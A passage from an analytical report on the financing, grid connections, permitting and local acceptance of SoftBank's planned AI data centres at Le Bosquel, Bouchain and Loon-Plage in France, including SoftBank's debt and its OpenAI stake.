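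The project company then signs a long lease with an anchor tenant, a large customer that normally has to pay for the capacity it reserves even if that capacity goes unused. Banks examine the tenant's finances closely. Ten years of rent from Microsoft is a very safe income, but the same promise from a start-up may be worth little unless a richer company guarantees it. OpenAI's ten-year lease in Ohio came with a guarantee from Nvidia.

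Once it has the lease, the project company can borrow the rest. It draws the loans in stages as construction progresses, and banks usually want the developer to spend its equity first or at the same pace. After the tenant moves in, the rent pays for running costs, then interest and loan repayments, and the owners keep what is left. The loans are normally non-recourse, which means that if the project fails, the banks can take over the project company but can't claim the shortfall from the developer. But banks often make the developer promise to finish the building, so the developer carries much of the risk until it opens.

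SoftBank has sites in France but no announced tenant. It can pay for studies and permit applications from its own cash, since these cost little by its standards. To borrow tens of billions of euros before it has a tenant, it would probably have to guarantee the loans itself and so lose the main advantage of project finance.

### What the first phase might cost SoftBank

If SoftBank pays 20 per cent of the €45 billion first phase as equity, its share would be €9 billion, or about $10.5 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used on 1 June. The project companies would borrow the remaining €36 billion.

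| How SoftBank finances the first phase | SoftBank's own money, € billion | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% equity, half of it from co-investors | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 20% equity, all from SoftBank | 9 | 10.5 |
| 30% equity, all from SoftBank | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| No project loans | 45 | 52.5 |

If Sesterce paid in proportion to its minority share of Le Bosquel, these sums would be slightly lower. If equity made up 20 per cent of the funding, the full €75 billion would require €15 billion of equity.

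SoftBank may have to pay its share early. According to Reuters (2026), Son told *La Tribune Dimanche* that SoftBank would invest the €45 billion over five years, which is €9 billion a year if spent evenly. If the banks insisted on using the equity first, SoftBank would pay for the whole first year alone, and the loans would build up over the next four. At 6 per cent, the interest would total roughly €4 billion if the sites earned no rent until the end of the five years. Rent should start sooner, because the newspaper expected Le Bosquel to open in 2028.

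The same assumptions give an idea of the rent. Repaying €36 billion at 6 per cent in equal instalments over 15 years costs €3.7 billion a year. If banks asked for income 30 per cent above the repayments as a margin of safety, the tenants would have to pay €4.8 billion a year on top of running costs, or just under €1.6 billion per gigawatt. If the banks wanted repayment within ten years, the length of OpenAI's Ohio lease, the tenants would have to pay just over €2 billion per gigawatt a year.

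A company that can afford the computers could probably also afford €1.6 billion a year in rent. Epoch AI puts the total cost of a one-gigawatt American site, including computers, at $8.5 billion a year, about five times as much. SoftBank therefore needs tenants that banks will trust to pay for ten or fifteen years, rather than tenants willing to pay an extraordinary rent.

### OpenAI, Ohio and Stargate

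An investment of €9 billion over several years is manageable for a company of SoftBank's size, but the French plan has to compete for funds with larger commitments. The most definite of these is to OpenAI. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* records $34.6 billion invested since September 2024 and a further $30 billion to be paid in three equal instalments on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026. The total of $64.6 billion buys about 13 per cent of OpenAI.

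SoftBank borrowed much of this money. In March it took out a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to repay with longer-term funding or asset sales. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group to Get 40 B. Dlrs for Investment in OpenAI* (2026) names the lenders as Japan's three largest banks, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. The loan had no collateral and was due in March 2027. SoftBank drew $10 billion from it on 1 July and paid the second instalment to OpenAI the same day, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

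SoftBank's American data centres have much bigger headline figures. Son has talked of $500 billion for Ohio, and SoftBank leads the financing of Stargate, the $500 billion programme it announced with OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is leading construction of a 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas, according to RCR Wireless' *AI landlord* (2026). SoftBank will not pay the full amount itself in either country, and the American totals include computers that tenants may buy.

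As a rough comparison, if the buildings in Ohio cost as much per gigawatt as the first phase in France, ten gigawatts would cost about $170 billion, and a 20 per cent share would be $34 billion. That is more than three times the French equity. If SoftBank runs short of money, France is the easier project to postpone, because only the Ohio project has a tenant.

webhosting.today (2026) reports that analysts, whom it does not name, regard the last €30 billion of the French plan as an aspiration that depends on the first phase and on SoftBank's finances. As a forecast this is reasonable, since a company that has to choose between sites will usually delay the ones it has not named.

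### The loan backed by OpenAI shares

SoftBank's 13 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $111 billion at the $852 billion valuation current in the summer, which is more than the French plan requires. But OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so SoftBank cannot easily sell them. It tried instead to borrow against them with a margin loan, under which the lender can demand more collateral if the shares fall in value.

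SoftBank first sought $10 billion through the OpenAI-backed loan. Some lenders hesitated, and by the end of May SoftBank and its bankers were mentioning a target as low as $6 billion, Berthelot reported. In early July SoftBank went back to the original amount and offered the banks a corporate guarantee, according to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026).

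SoftBank signed the full $10 billion loan on 5 August. *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives the terms from SoftBank's filing. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Apollo and Sumitomo Mitsui arranged the two-year loan. SoftBank can use the money for general purposes, so in principle some of it could go to France. If the value of OpenAI's preferred shares falls sharply, the borrower may have to provide cash as extra collateral or repay early.

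The guarantee is the important change because it lets lenders claim from SoftBank itself if the loan goes bad. Without it, they might have had little to claim beyond the OpenAI shares. So SoftBank got its $10 billion largely because lenders trusted SoftBank, and the loan is weaker evidence of whether they trust OpenAI. Makiko Yoshimura, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, had already called OpenAI very fragile because it is a start-up facing fierce competition, 金融界 reports, but she considered the credit of Arm, SoftBank's chip designer, sound. SoftBank has a separate $20 billion margin loan backed by Arm shares.

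Hoffman (2026), in *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets*, objects that SoftBank had bought part of the OpenAI stake with money from many of the same lenders. Son has borrowed against his holdings before, including Alibaba and Yahoo, but she notes that those were profitable businesses. Investors commonly buy shares with one loan and pledge them for another, but this becomes dangerous when the shares fall. SoftBank would owe money on both loans, and the lenders would be asking for cash when it was hardest to raise.

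Although OpenAI has no announced part in the French plan, that could still affect it, because the parent company that would have to pay a margin call also has to supply the French equity.

### SoftBank's finances from August to November

SoftBank's results for April to June, published on 6 August, looked comfortable. Net profit fell by 17.7 per cent, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Logs 17.7 Pct Net Profit Fall for April-June* (2026), but profits on investments nearly quadrupled to ¥1,859 billion because Intel's shares rose. SoftBank had agreed to invest $2 billion in Intel the year before, and it gained $8.2 billion on the stake in the quarter, according to Webull. If SoftBank still held all its Intel shares at the end of June, they were probably worth about as much as all the French equity in the example above.

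SoftBank sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.83 billion in October 2025 and planned to put part of the money into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). Selling more shares is probably the simplest way for SoftBank to pay its part of the French investment, although every sale leaves it more dependent on OpenAI and Arm.

SoftBank prefers to measure its debt by its loan-to-value ratio, which is its net debt divided by the value of its investments. The ratio fell from 17 per cent in March to 13 per cent in June, and Yoshimitsu Goto, the chief financial officer, called the company's financial position healthy. According to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2026 earnings summary*, the company's policy is to keep the ratio below 25 per cent and hold enough cash to cover at least two years of bond repayments.

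The ratio leaves out some debt because SoftBank Group subtracts borrowing backed by assets from both its debt and the value of its investments, according to its 2026 annual report. If a company with shares worth 100 and net debt of 13 borrowed 10 against those shares to buy more, it would have net debt of 23 and shares worth 110. The ratio would normally be 21 per cent, but SoftBank's method would keep it at 13 per cent.

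The method makes sense when lenders can claim only the pledged shares, but less so for a loan that SoftBank has guaranteed, like the one backed by OpenAI shares. The ratio can also change quickly. With no new debt, it would rise from 13 per cent to the 25 per cent limit if SoftBank's investments lost 48 per cent of their value. SoftBank's own shares have fallen by about that much since June.

Cash was tighter than the ratio suggested. It fell from ¥3.5 trillion to ¥2.3 trillion (about $14 billion) as SoftBank repaid bonds and made investments, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. Paying all the French equity from this cash at once would use three quarters of it, and SoftBank's policy is to reserve much of its cash for bondholders.

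In September SoftBank replaced much of its short-term debt. About 20 banks lent it $11.87 billion for two years, more than the $10 billion it had asked for, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). SoftBank also said it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion of the bridge loan on 15 September, six months early. Later that month it sold more than $11 billion of junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade and pay more interest because they are riskier. Wilkins (2026), in *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion*, calls it the largest corporate junk-bond sale ever.

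The bond sale brought SoftBank's fundraising from bonds and loans in 2026 to about $48 billion, apparently excluding the bridge loan. In nine months it had raised almost as much as the first phase in France will cost. Banks and bond investors were still willing to lend to SoftBank on a huge scale, but they were lending mainly for OpenAI, and the new debt only postpones the repayments. The September loan and the one backed by OpenAI shares, together nearly $22 billion, fall due in August and September 2028. By then SoftBank should be opening Le Bosquel and spending heavily at its other French sites.

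In November, SoftBank reported a loss of $7 billion for July to September, its first quarterly loss in about two years, after a profit of $2.17 billion the quarter before. Wilkins, citing the Financial Times, attributes at least $3.7 billion of the loss to the Ohio development. SoftBank first linked that amount to financing for "existing and planned" data-centre projects there, then said it was "completely unrelated" to Ohio.

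The correction matters because SoftBank wants to finance its French sites in the same way as its American ones. If the financing for the Ohio site can lose $3.7 billion in a quarter, years before the site is complete, the French project companies could produce similar losses. If SoftBank's second explanation is right, we can learn little about data centres from the loss.

SoftBank is an investment company, so its profit rises and falls with the market value of what it owns, and a loss on paper is different from cash paid out. Wilkins's conclusion that it is "hemorrhaging money" therefore goes too far. Wilkins also mistakenly calls SoftBank a bank and describes its $60 billion purchase of OpenAI shares as debt financing. But the fall in SoftBank's share price is a real problem. The shares had lost nearly half their value since June, which Wilkins attributes partly to downgrades by rating agencies.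 A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares, and a lower rating makes it more expensive to borrow.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would not go public in 2026 while it dealt with safety concerns. A listing would turn SoftBank's preferred shares in OpenAI into ordinary shares that it could eventually sell, so the delay removes one of the most obvious ways to pay for the French data centres without borrowing more.

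### Who would rent the French capacity

Son was probably describing SoftBank's business in general when he said "we have hyperscalers as our customers". In the transcript, he says this while explaining why SoftBank can use project finance, and two sentences later he says it is already doing so in the United States. If he had signed Microsoft or Google for Dunkirk, he would have had good reason to name them while standing beside the French president. Some reports in June nevertheless implied that SoftBank already had customers for the French project. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, wrote that Son had noted major cloud providers "among the venture's customers".

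TechRepublic noted the same day that SoftBank had disclosed no anchor tenants, and SoftBank has announced none since. It may be negotiating privately, and developers often have no lease at this stage because tenants want a date for the electricity supply before they commit. But the first phase is three or four times as large as France's whole commercial data-centre market in 2025, so SoftBank can't rely on many small customers and will probably need one or more of the world's largest buyers of computing.

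OpenAI is the obvious candidate to be a customer. It already rents from SoftBank in Ohio, SB Energy is building for it in Texas, and SoftBank owns a large part of it. OpenAI has announced no role in the French plan, but it paused its British project partly because of electricity prices, which are lower in France.

OpenAI would be a risky tenant for SoftBank's lenders. The value of SoftBank's largest AI investment and of the collateral for its $10 billion loan already depends on OpenAI. If OpenAI also paid the rent in Dunkirk, trouble at OpenAI could cut the value of SoftBank's shares, trigger a demand for cash and stop the French income all at once. A cloud company with large profits would spread the risk better, and banks would probably require a smaller share of the funding to be equity.

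SoftBank could also rent the buildings to SB Neo, its new AI cloud company, which will compete with companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius. SoftBank Corp., the group's telecoms subsidiary, owns 51 per cent of SB Neo and SoftBank Group owns the other 49, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings*. The owners are considering non-recourse loans to fund SB Neo.

Everything SB Neo's owners have announced about it concerns the United States. Chiang (2026), in *SoftBank targets AI cloud market with 10GW US rental plan*, reports that it will start operating in the financial year from April 2027 to March 2028. In August, SoftBank News (2026) described it as an American business that would expand in phases. Le Bosquel could be open within a year or so of SB Neo's launch, so SB Neo might eventually operate computers there, but its owners have not said that it will serve Europe.

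Even if it did, SB Neo would not solve the financing problem in France. It is a new company with no long record of paying rent, and SoftBank owns it, so a bank would still ask which outside customers were paying SB Neo. SoftBank would also have to find money for the computers, which cost more than the buildings. With 10 gigawatts planned in the United States, SB Neo may compete with the French data centres for SoftBank's money before it becomes their customer.

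### Son's earlier promises

Sceptics of the French plan can point to Stargate. In December 2024 Son promised President-elect Donald Trump that SoftBank would invest $100 billion in the United States. In a recording broadcast by WBUR (2025), Son recalled at the White House that Trump had urged him to make it $200 billion, and that he had come back a month later with $500 billion. He said the Stargate partners would "immediately start deploying $100 billion" and aim for the full amount within four years.

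By August 2025 the project was taking "a little longer than our initial timeline", Goto said. He blamed long negotiations with other parties and the choice of sites, according to iTiger's *SoftBank Group swings to profit in first quarter, Stargate timeline delayed*.

The French plan grew in a similar way, from 2 gigawatts to 5. In both cases Son gave a head of state a much bigger number before he had the customers and loans to support it. But the French plan has avoided one cause of Stargate's delay, because SoftBank named the first three sites when it announced the plan.

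Stargate was late, but it has produced some projects. SB Energy is building in Texas, the Ohio project has a tenant, and SoftBank bought about $4.5 billion of American power and data-centre assets in the spring of 2026 alone. That is still far less than the White House speech suggested. The Next Web calls Son's record on execution "more complicated" than his record on vision, which seems fair, since he backed both Alibaba and the failed office company WeWork.

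Son answers the doubts by arguing that demand will bring in the money. At the Élysée, he said AI was a growing industry "with lots of demand, so this scale can be achieved", and that SoftBank had "the model" and "the momentum" from its American projects. His argument was stronger by August, when OpenAI signed the Ohio lease, because SoftBank then had a very large site where its model had attracted a tenant. That does not mean a tenant will want 3.1 gigawatts in northern France. AI companies may fill their American sites first if they slow down, or if cheaper Chinese models start a price war, as 金融界 warns.

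SoftBank's supporters can also cite its record with OpenAI. It completed a $30 billion investment in the company in 2025. On 1 July 2026 it paid the second instalment of a further $30 billion on time, with borrowed money, while some lenders were still hesitating over the loan against its shares. A signed contract fixed the amounts and dates of those payments, whereas SoftBank has published no comparable schedule for France.

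## June to December 2026: electricity, permits and local consent

SoftBank's lenders will want to see permits and a date for the electricity supply, as well as a tenant. Le Bosquel is the best documented of the three sites. On 17 August 2026 the developer there and RTE, the grid operator, jointly wrote to the Commission nationale du débat public, the French commission that oversees public debate on large projects, asking it to supervise a consultation on the campus and its high-voltage connection. On 2 September the commission appointed two guarantors, Jean-Michel Stievenard and Jean Raymond Wattiez. Its *Décision n° 2026 / 77 / LE BOSQUEL AI FACTORY / 1* (2026) names the developer as Silver Bands France Computcenter Bosquel SAS, presumably the project company of SoftBank's joint venture with Sesterce.

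### From a site to a working data centre

A developer starts by securing the land, usually with a promise of a lease. It then asks RTE for a connection. RTE studies how much power the surrounding network can deliver and replies with a technical and financial proposal (*proposition technique et financière*), which describes the works and estimates their cost and completion date. The developer reserves the power by signing this proposal. The two sides later sign a connection agreement with the final terms, and RTE builds the lines and substations.

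Consultation takes place while the project can still change. People must first be able to debate whether to build at all, according to the Commission nationale du débat public (2026). The law allows between fifteen days and three months for the consultation. The guarantors, who do not rule on the project, check that the developer informs people properly and answers their questions, then publish a report to which the developer must reply.

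The developer also has to assess the project's effects on water, wildlife, air, noise and landscape. An independent environmental authority publishes an opinion on the assessment, and residents can comment. The prefect, who represents the state in the department, then decides whether to grant an environmental authorisation, which a very large data centre normally needs, partly because of its backup generators. The mayor usually decides separately whether to grant the building permit. Opponents can challenge either decision in court.

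A developer cannot apply for permits until a consultation under the commission has finished, according to Cerdd, a sustainable-development resource centre in Hauts-de-France. Failing to consult properly also creates a legal flaw in the permits. This helps explain why a developer might ask for a consultation it could have avoided. The Commission nationale du débat public's *Communiqué de décisions* (2026) lists Le Bosquel under the same article of the environmental code that the AI campus at Fouju, near Paris, used for its voluntary consultation. The Fouju consultation lasted six weeks, and RTE was again joint developer, according to Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation publique* (2025).

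Some developers complain that consultation slows projects down. Cerdd replies that several recent government-commissioned reports looked at public participation, and none found that early consultation delays projects.

Macron said on 1 June that work would begin within months, but this was never likely for the main buildings at Le Bosquel. If the consultation opened in October and lasted six weeks, like the one at Fouju, the guarantors would report around the end of the year, and the developer could apply for permits early in 2027. If the permits took nine months, construction would start in the autumn. A data centre takes two years to build on average, according to Sia Partners, so Le Bosquel would open in late 2029. That would still meet Macron's target, but *La Tribune Dimanche* had expected an opening in 2028. SoftBank could probably get closer to that date by finishing one building early.

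### Fast-track connections and projects of major national interest

French officials use "fast track" for several things. A fast-track grid connection shortens the wait for electricity at a particular site. With or without such a connection, a project can also be given the status of project of major national interest (*projet d'intérêt national majeur*), which speeds up planning decisions.

| | Fast-track grid connection | Project of major national interest |
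|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The state, on RTE's advice | The government, by decree |
| What it covers | A site for very large electricity users | A named project |
| What it shortens | The wait for power | Changes to local plans and some permit decisions |
| What it leaves in place | Environmental assessment, consultation, building permit | Environmental assessment, consultation, grid works |

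The port of Dunkirk published the terms of the grid procedure in its tender for another data centre, on a plot outside Loon-Plage. The procedure is open only to projects of at least 400 megawatts. The winner had to reach a connection commitment with RTE by 14 September 2026. Within three months of signing the promise of a lease, it had to sign the final commitment and pay 30 per cent of the connection cost. The port said RTE would then supply up to 700 megawatts in three and a half to four years.

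A developer that signed in September 2026 would therefore get its full power between March and September 2030. SoftBank has to deliver its first phase by 2031, so even the fast procedure leaves little room for delay. RTE can save some time by including its own works in the data centre's environmental assessment, which avoids a second assessment for the power line.

The government grants major-national-interest status by decree under article L. 300-6-2 of the planning code, according to the Ministère de la transition écologique's *Instruction interministérielle du 11 août 2026* (2026). The state can then change a local plan that blocks the project, and the prefect issues the building permit instead of the mayor. The decree can also recognise an overriding public interest in the project, which is one of the conditions for allowing a developer to destroy the habitat of protected species. Opponents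 often challenge that recognition in court.

Parliament opened the status to data centres only in May 2026, in a law on simplifying economic life published in the official journal on 27 May, three days before SoftBank announced its plan. Article 35 of the law changes how the state authorises data centres (Gossement, 2026, *Centres de données (data centers)*). Also in May, *Plug Baby Plug* (2026), by the Groupe de travail numérique sur l’électrification des usages, listed access to the status as the first of its 19 proposals. The second was a wider administrative "fast track", which would be a third use of that term and would cover both a project and its grid connection.

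Critics say the status weakens local democracy. *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), from the French economic intelligence school EGE, accepts that the status speeds up procedures but says it deprives local elected officials of leverage, and recommends giving them new tools. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale said in a written question to the government that the status reduced the requirements for public consultation and environmental precaution. The objection has some force where a mayor opposes a project, but less at Le Bosquel, where the local authorities chose the developer and the public-debate commission is supervising a consultation.

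### The 1.3-gigawatt project

On 10 November, Eastmoney carried a one-sentence item from the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press) that reported "fast-track status" for SoftBank's 1.3-gigawatt project. The item did not name the site or specify the kind of status.

Major-national-interest status for Le Bosquel is the most likely explanation. The site was already on the government's list for fast-track grid connections in January, so it did not need to obtain that access in November. But major-national-interest status had been open to data centres for less than six months by then. The size also fits if 1.3 gigawatts is the grid power needed to run 1 gigawatt of computers.

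Loon-Plage is the main alternative. It had no clear place on the January list, so a new fast-track connection there would make sense. But its share of the first phase is 1.7 gigawatts. If SoftBank had settled on 1.3 gigawatts for the whole site, it would need another site about the size of Bouchain to make up the missing 400 megawatts. The item could also refer to only an initial stage at Loon-Plage. Bouchain and the port's plot, which has only 700 megawatts, are both too small to be the site.

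The term "fast-track" does not make clear which status was meant. EDF used it for the state's grid-connection system when announcing the Montereau data centre with OpCore. In SoftBank Group's announcement, however, the economy minister spoke of the government's efforts to "fast track procedures for strategic projects". A major-national-interest decree would name the project, so its text would settle the question.

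Neither status would give SoftBank permission to build. With grid priority, it would still need permits for Le Bosquel and Loon-Plage, and major-national-interest status would not bring the electricity any sooner.

### The grid around Dunkirk

France's high-voltage grid is less congested than others in Europe, but its layout suits the factories of the 1980s and 1990s. RTE's *Raccordement de l'industrie* (2025) describes the grid as ill-suited to the low-carbon industry expected between 2025 and 2040. RTE had signed contracts with more than 140 projects by February 2025.

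The Dunkirk area used about 600 megawatts at the start of 2026, and the existing network had no room for new projects, according to *Délibération n°2026-21* (2026) by CRE, the French energy regulator. SoftBank's data centre at Loon-Plage would draw almost three times as much as the whole area uses now.

RTE plans to solve this with a new substation at Puythouck, in the neighbouring town of Grande-Synthe. The substation will lower electricity from 400,000 volts, the highest voltage on the French grid, to 225,000 volts for large users nearby. New lines will connect it to another substation, Flandre Maritime, which RTE is building to replace a worn-out one. The work should create 5.2 gigawatts of connection capacity in 2029.

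CRE authorised the scheme on 27 January 2026, before SoftBank had announced anything in France. By then RTE had signed proposals for 1,615 megawatts, and it counted 3.3 gigawatts including other requests and likely projects. If all of them went ahead, 1.9 gigawatts would remain, so SoftBank's 1.7 gigawatts would just fit. CRE also looked at smaller schemes of about 3 gigawatts and found that they would save little money. If it had chosen one of those, the demand RTE had already counted would have taken all the capacity.

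The government authorised the Puythouck substation and its lines on 8 February 2026, almost nine months after RTE applied on 16 May 2025. RTE needed special permission because the route crosses Loon-Plage and three other communes covered by the coastal protection law, partly through land that planners had kept clear between built-up areas. Before the decision, the urban community of Dunkirk, the environmental authority and a departmental commission on landscape gave opinions, and a public inquiry ran from 13 October to 14 November 2025. The Ministère de la ville et du logement's *Arrêté du 8 février 2026* (2026) does not exempt RTE from any other authorisations it needs.

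The new capacity costs €312 million, or €60,000 a megawatt. The tariffs that all network users pay cover 30 per cent, and the users in the area that benefit from the capacity share the rest, at €42,000 a megawatt. If SoftBank connected 1.7 gigawatts in this area, it would owe about €71 million, plus the cost of its own link. That is very little for a site that might cost nearly €25 billion, and SoftBank could lose much more if the substation opens late.

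SoftBank may instead connect directly to the Flandre Maritime substation, as RTE proposes for the port's plot three kilometres away. CRE does not list Flandre Maritime among the substations whose users share the cost of Puythouck. SoftBank has not published a connection plan for Loon-Plage. The data centre could be in any of several places, as the port's land includes a 200-hectare zone for new industry.

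### The grid at Le Bosquel and Bouchain

The state put Le Bosquel on the fast-track list because of its position on the grid, so it should be easier to connect than Loon-Plage. The consultation covers the buildings and the very-high-voltage line to the campus. RTE is one of the two developers, so residents can question it about the line's route before either developer applies for permits.

EDF has operated power stations at Bouchain for decades, so the site already has high-voltage equipment, and lines that carry power out can also bring it in. But a grid that can absorb the output of a 250-megawatt coal plant may not be able to deliver 400 megawatts to a data centre on a cold evening, when other demand is high. RTE still has to check this, and the gas plant on the site needs its own connection.

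Bouchain was not one of the five fast-track sites that the government named in January. The state could add it later, because SoftBank plans 400 megawatts there, exactly the minimum for the procedure. Any cut in the planned capacity would disqualify the site. EDF and SoftBank had announced no connection agreement by early December.

### How much electricity the plan would use

Running at full load all year, the first phase would use about 27 terawatt-hours (TWh), equal to 6 per cent of French electricity consumption in 2025. The full plan would use about 44 TWh, equal to 10 per cent.

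France's net electricity exports averaged 10.5 gigawatts over the year. The country could have supplied the first phase on most days without building another power station, but would have sold less to its neighbours. The first phase would use the full output of about three of the 57 reactors counted in The Paypers' *France secures EUR 93 bln in investment*.

SoftBank's sites would probably use less electricity than this. Data centres fill up over several years, and operators keep spare capacity in case equipment fails or customers expand. Computers seldom all draw their maximum power at once, and cooling equipment is sized for the hottest day of the year but uses less power on other days. The table shows annual use at different average loads.

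| Average load | First phase, 3.1 GW | Full plan, 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 TWh | 44 TWh |
| 80% | 22 TWh | 35 TWh |
| 60% | 16 TWh | 26 TWh |
| 15% | 4 TWh | 7 TWh |

Once the sites are full, 60 to 80 per cent of their contracted power seems a more reasonable guess than the lowest figure. The lowest figure has some support, since the eight French data centres in RTE's count were drawing only 15 per cent. But a site full of AI machines should run much closer to its limit than a building that rents space to hundreds of companies, because the machines are too expensive to leave idle.

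The figures could be too low if SoftBank's 3.1 gigawatts covers only the computers. In that case, if the rest of each site adds 30 per cent, the first phase would use 35 TWh a year at full load.

EDF is due to add two nuclear reactors at Gravelines, a few kilometres from Loon-Plage, which would raise the power station's capacity from 5,400 to 8,600 megawatts. The new reactors would produce slightly more than the first phase could use, but the port expects them in 2038 or 2039, about eight years after SoftBank is supposed to open that phase.

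### The queue for connections

Developers in the most congested parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a grid connection, longer than they need to obtain permits and build. *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (Loupia, 2026) attributes this finding to the Institut Paris Region, the region's planning agency. The agency partly blames phantom projects, which can hold places in RTE's queue. According to Sia Partners, Amazon has said connections can take up to seven years, particularly in Europe. Three to four years at a fast-track site is attractive by comparison.

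The queue also makes it hard to tell how much electricity France will need. A developer has good reason to reserve more than it can use, or to reserve power at several sites and build on one. RTE might then plan for demand that never appears, and developers that already have customers might have to wait behind others that have none.

In November 2026 the Shift Project, a French think tank that works to reduce the economy's dependence on fossil fuels, warned of an uncoordinated race for electricity. It reported that the power reserved for data-centre projects had risen from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 14 in November 2025 and almost 21 in October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). Breizh-Info is a partisan news site, but the November 2025 figure matches the one RTE published. The Shift Project also estimated that French data centres could use up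 to 117 TWh a year by 2050.

The 2050 figure of 117 TWh is about a quarter of all the electricity France used in 2025 and more than its record exports. Reaching it would also require data centres to use much of the capacity in the queue, since 117 TWh a year is an average draw of 13.4 gigawatts, almost two thirds of everything developers had reserved by October. The figure is an upper limit, useful as a warning of what the state could have to supply if it keeps granting reservations without choosing between them.

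RTE and CRE have partly answered the Shift Project's complaint. Marquet (2026) lists a "use it or lose it" rule among their recent measures, under which developers can lose power they reserve but do not use. The advance payment at Dunkirk should also discourage speculation, since a developer with no serious plan is unlikely to pay 30 per cent of a connection's cost. Neither measure addresses the harder part of the complaint, which is how France should choose which genuine projects to supply first.

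The government has mostly been trying to increase electricity demand. The working group behind *Plug Baby Plug* wanted to connect digital companies more quickly, and RTE's annual review called for faster industrial and digital projects to use the surplus. This is reasonable for the next few years, because France has surplus electricity and few large new customers for it. By 2050, cars, heating and steel may need the same electricity. SoftBank's sites would still be connected then, so the state has to consider both periods before it grants a connection.

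Other electricity users bear some of the risk that new grid capacity goes unused. RTE is building 5.2 gigawatts of capacity around Dunkirk, but developers had signed for only 1.615 gigawatts as of January. RTE expects to recover €218 million from developers. If nobody else connected, those already signed up would pay at most €68 million, and other network users would probably have to cover the remaining €150 million. This would be less likely if SoftBank built its planned data centres.

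### Land, water, heat and noise

Land use is likely to be more sensitive at Le Bosquel than at Bouchain. France is trying to limit how much farmland, forest and natural land it builds on between 2021 and 2031. Le Bosquel's campus would cover 33 hectares of a new business park. Bouchain is an old power-station site, and building on already developed land generally does not count towards the limit.

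The state can count land for projects of national importance against a national allowance instead of local authorities' own allowances. Industrial projects with major-national-interest status can qualify. But the national allowance was 97 per cent taken up in August, and ministers told prefects to select only the most strategic and advanced projects and to identify any that had stalled. Including Le Bosquel could matter a good deal to neighbouring communes that want to build houses or workshops, though it would not speed up the site's permits.

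Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the site's water use depends on how the operator removes that heat. Evaporating water is efficient, but a one-gigawatt site that relied on evaporation alone would use about 35,000 cubic metres a day at full load, as much as the households of a city of more than 200,000 people. Closed circuits use very little water because they recirculate it, although they normally need more electricity on hot days.

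Google told the public-debate commission that its planned data centre at Châteauroux, in central France, would have a closed cooling circuit without evaporation, because the site would use the town's drinking water. SoftBank promised only to minimise water use at Le Bosquel, a promise that residents would find much harder to check than a commitment to the same kind of circuit.

Waste heat is easier to use near Dunkirk, where a heat network is planned, than at Le Bosquel. A data centre at Loon-Plage could supply the network, though data-centre heat is cooler than a steelworks' and may need heat pumps. Le Bosquel is a village, and nearby homes could use only a tiny part of the heat from a gigawatt of computers.

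Data centres make noise from fans, which run day and night, and from regular tests of backup generators. Le Bosquel's site is beside a motorway, which would cover some of the noise during the day but less of it at night. Bouchain's site is next to a power station, so residents are used to industry but may not be willing to accept more.

### Support and opposition

In May, SoftBank quoted local leaders at Le Bosquel and Dunkirk, all of whom welcomed the plan. They had helped attract the investment, so their support is not a good measure of what people living beside the sites think. The consultation at Le Bosquel will give residents and associations a formal way to give their views, which the guarantors will have to report.

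The state chose its 63 recommended data centre sites partly for their "acceptabilité locale" (local acceptability), according to the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique. Marquet notes that the industry has also begun to worry about local acceptance. EDF said it had paid particular attention to whether the Bouchain data centre could fit sustainably into its surroundings, but it did not publish SoftBank's proposals on noise or water.

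Fouju is the best guide to what could go wrong. The project there had state support, a fast-track connection and a voluntary consultation under the commission. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale still asked the government about the project's effects on the environment, the economy and local democracy. By October 2026 lawsuits were blocking the campus, according to Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir, le paradoxe énergétique du projet Mistral* (2026). This opinion article strongly opposes the challengers, so its account of their motives may be unreliable. If the courts can hold up Fouju a year after its consultation, they can also hold up Le Bosquel.

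SoftBank has some advantages over the Fouju consortium. Two of its sites are in areas with a long industrial history, and the third is on land that local authorities had already set aside for business. SoftBank can also learn from the arguments at Fouju before it files its applications. A court case would still be a serious problem, because banks are reluctant to release money while a judge could cancel a permit, and SoftBank has only about four years to finish the first phase.

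### Status in early December 2026

The table gives the last dated step for each site. The undated 1.3-gigawatt approval reported on 10 November has a separate row because it could be for either Le Bosquel or Loon-Plage.

| Site | Last dated step | Electricity | Main steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Bosquel, 1 GW | 2 September 2026: commission appoints guarantors | On the fast-track list since January; up to 1.4 GW possible | Complete the consultation, obtain permits, build the grid connection |
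| Bouchain, 400 MW | 30 May 2026: SoftBank is EDF's preferred bidder | No connection agreement announced | Complete studies, sign the lease, obtain permits |
| Loon-Plage, about 1.7 GW | 30 May 2026: SoftBank names the town | Puythouck substation authorised on 8 February, due in 2029; no connection agreement announced | Identify the plot, consult, obtain permits, secure a connection |
| Site not named, 1.3 GW | 10 November 2026: report of "fast-track status" | Depends on the site | Confirm the site and the kind of status |
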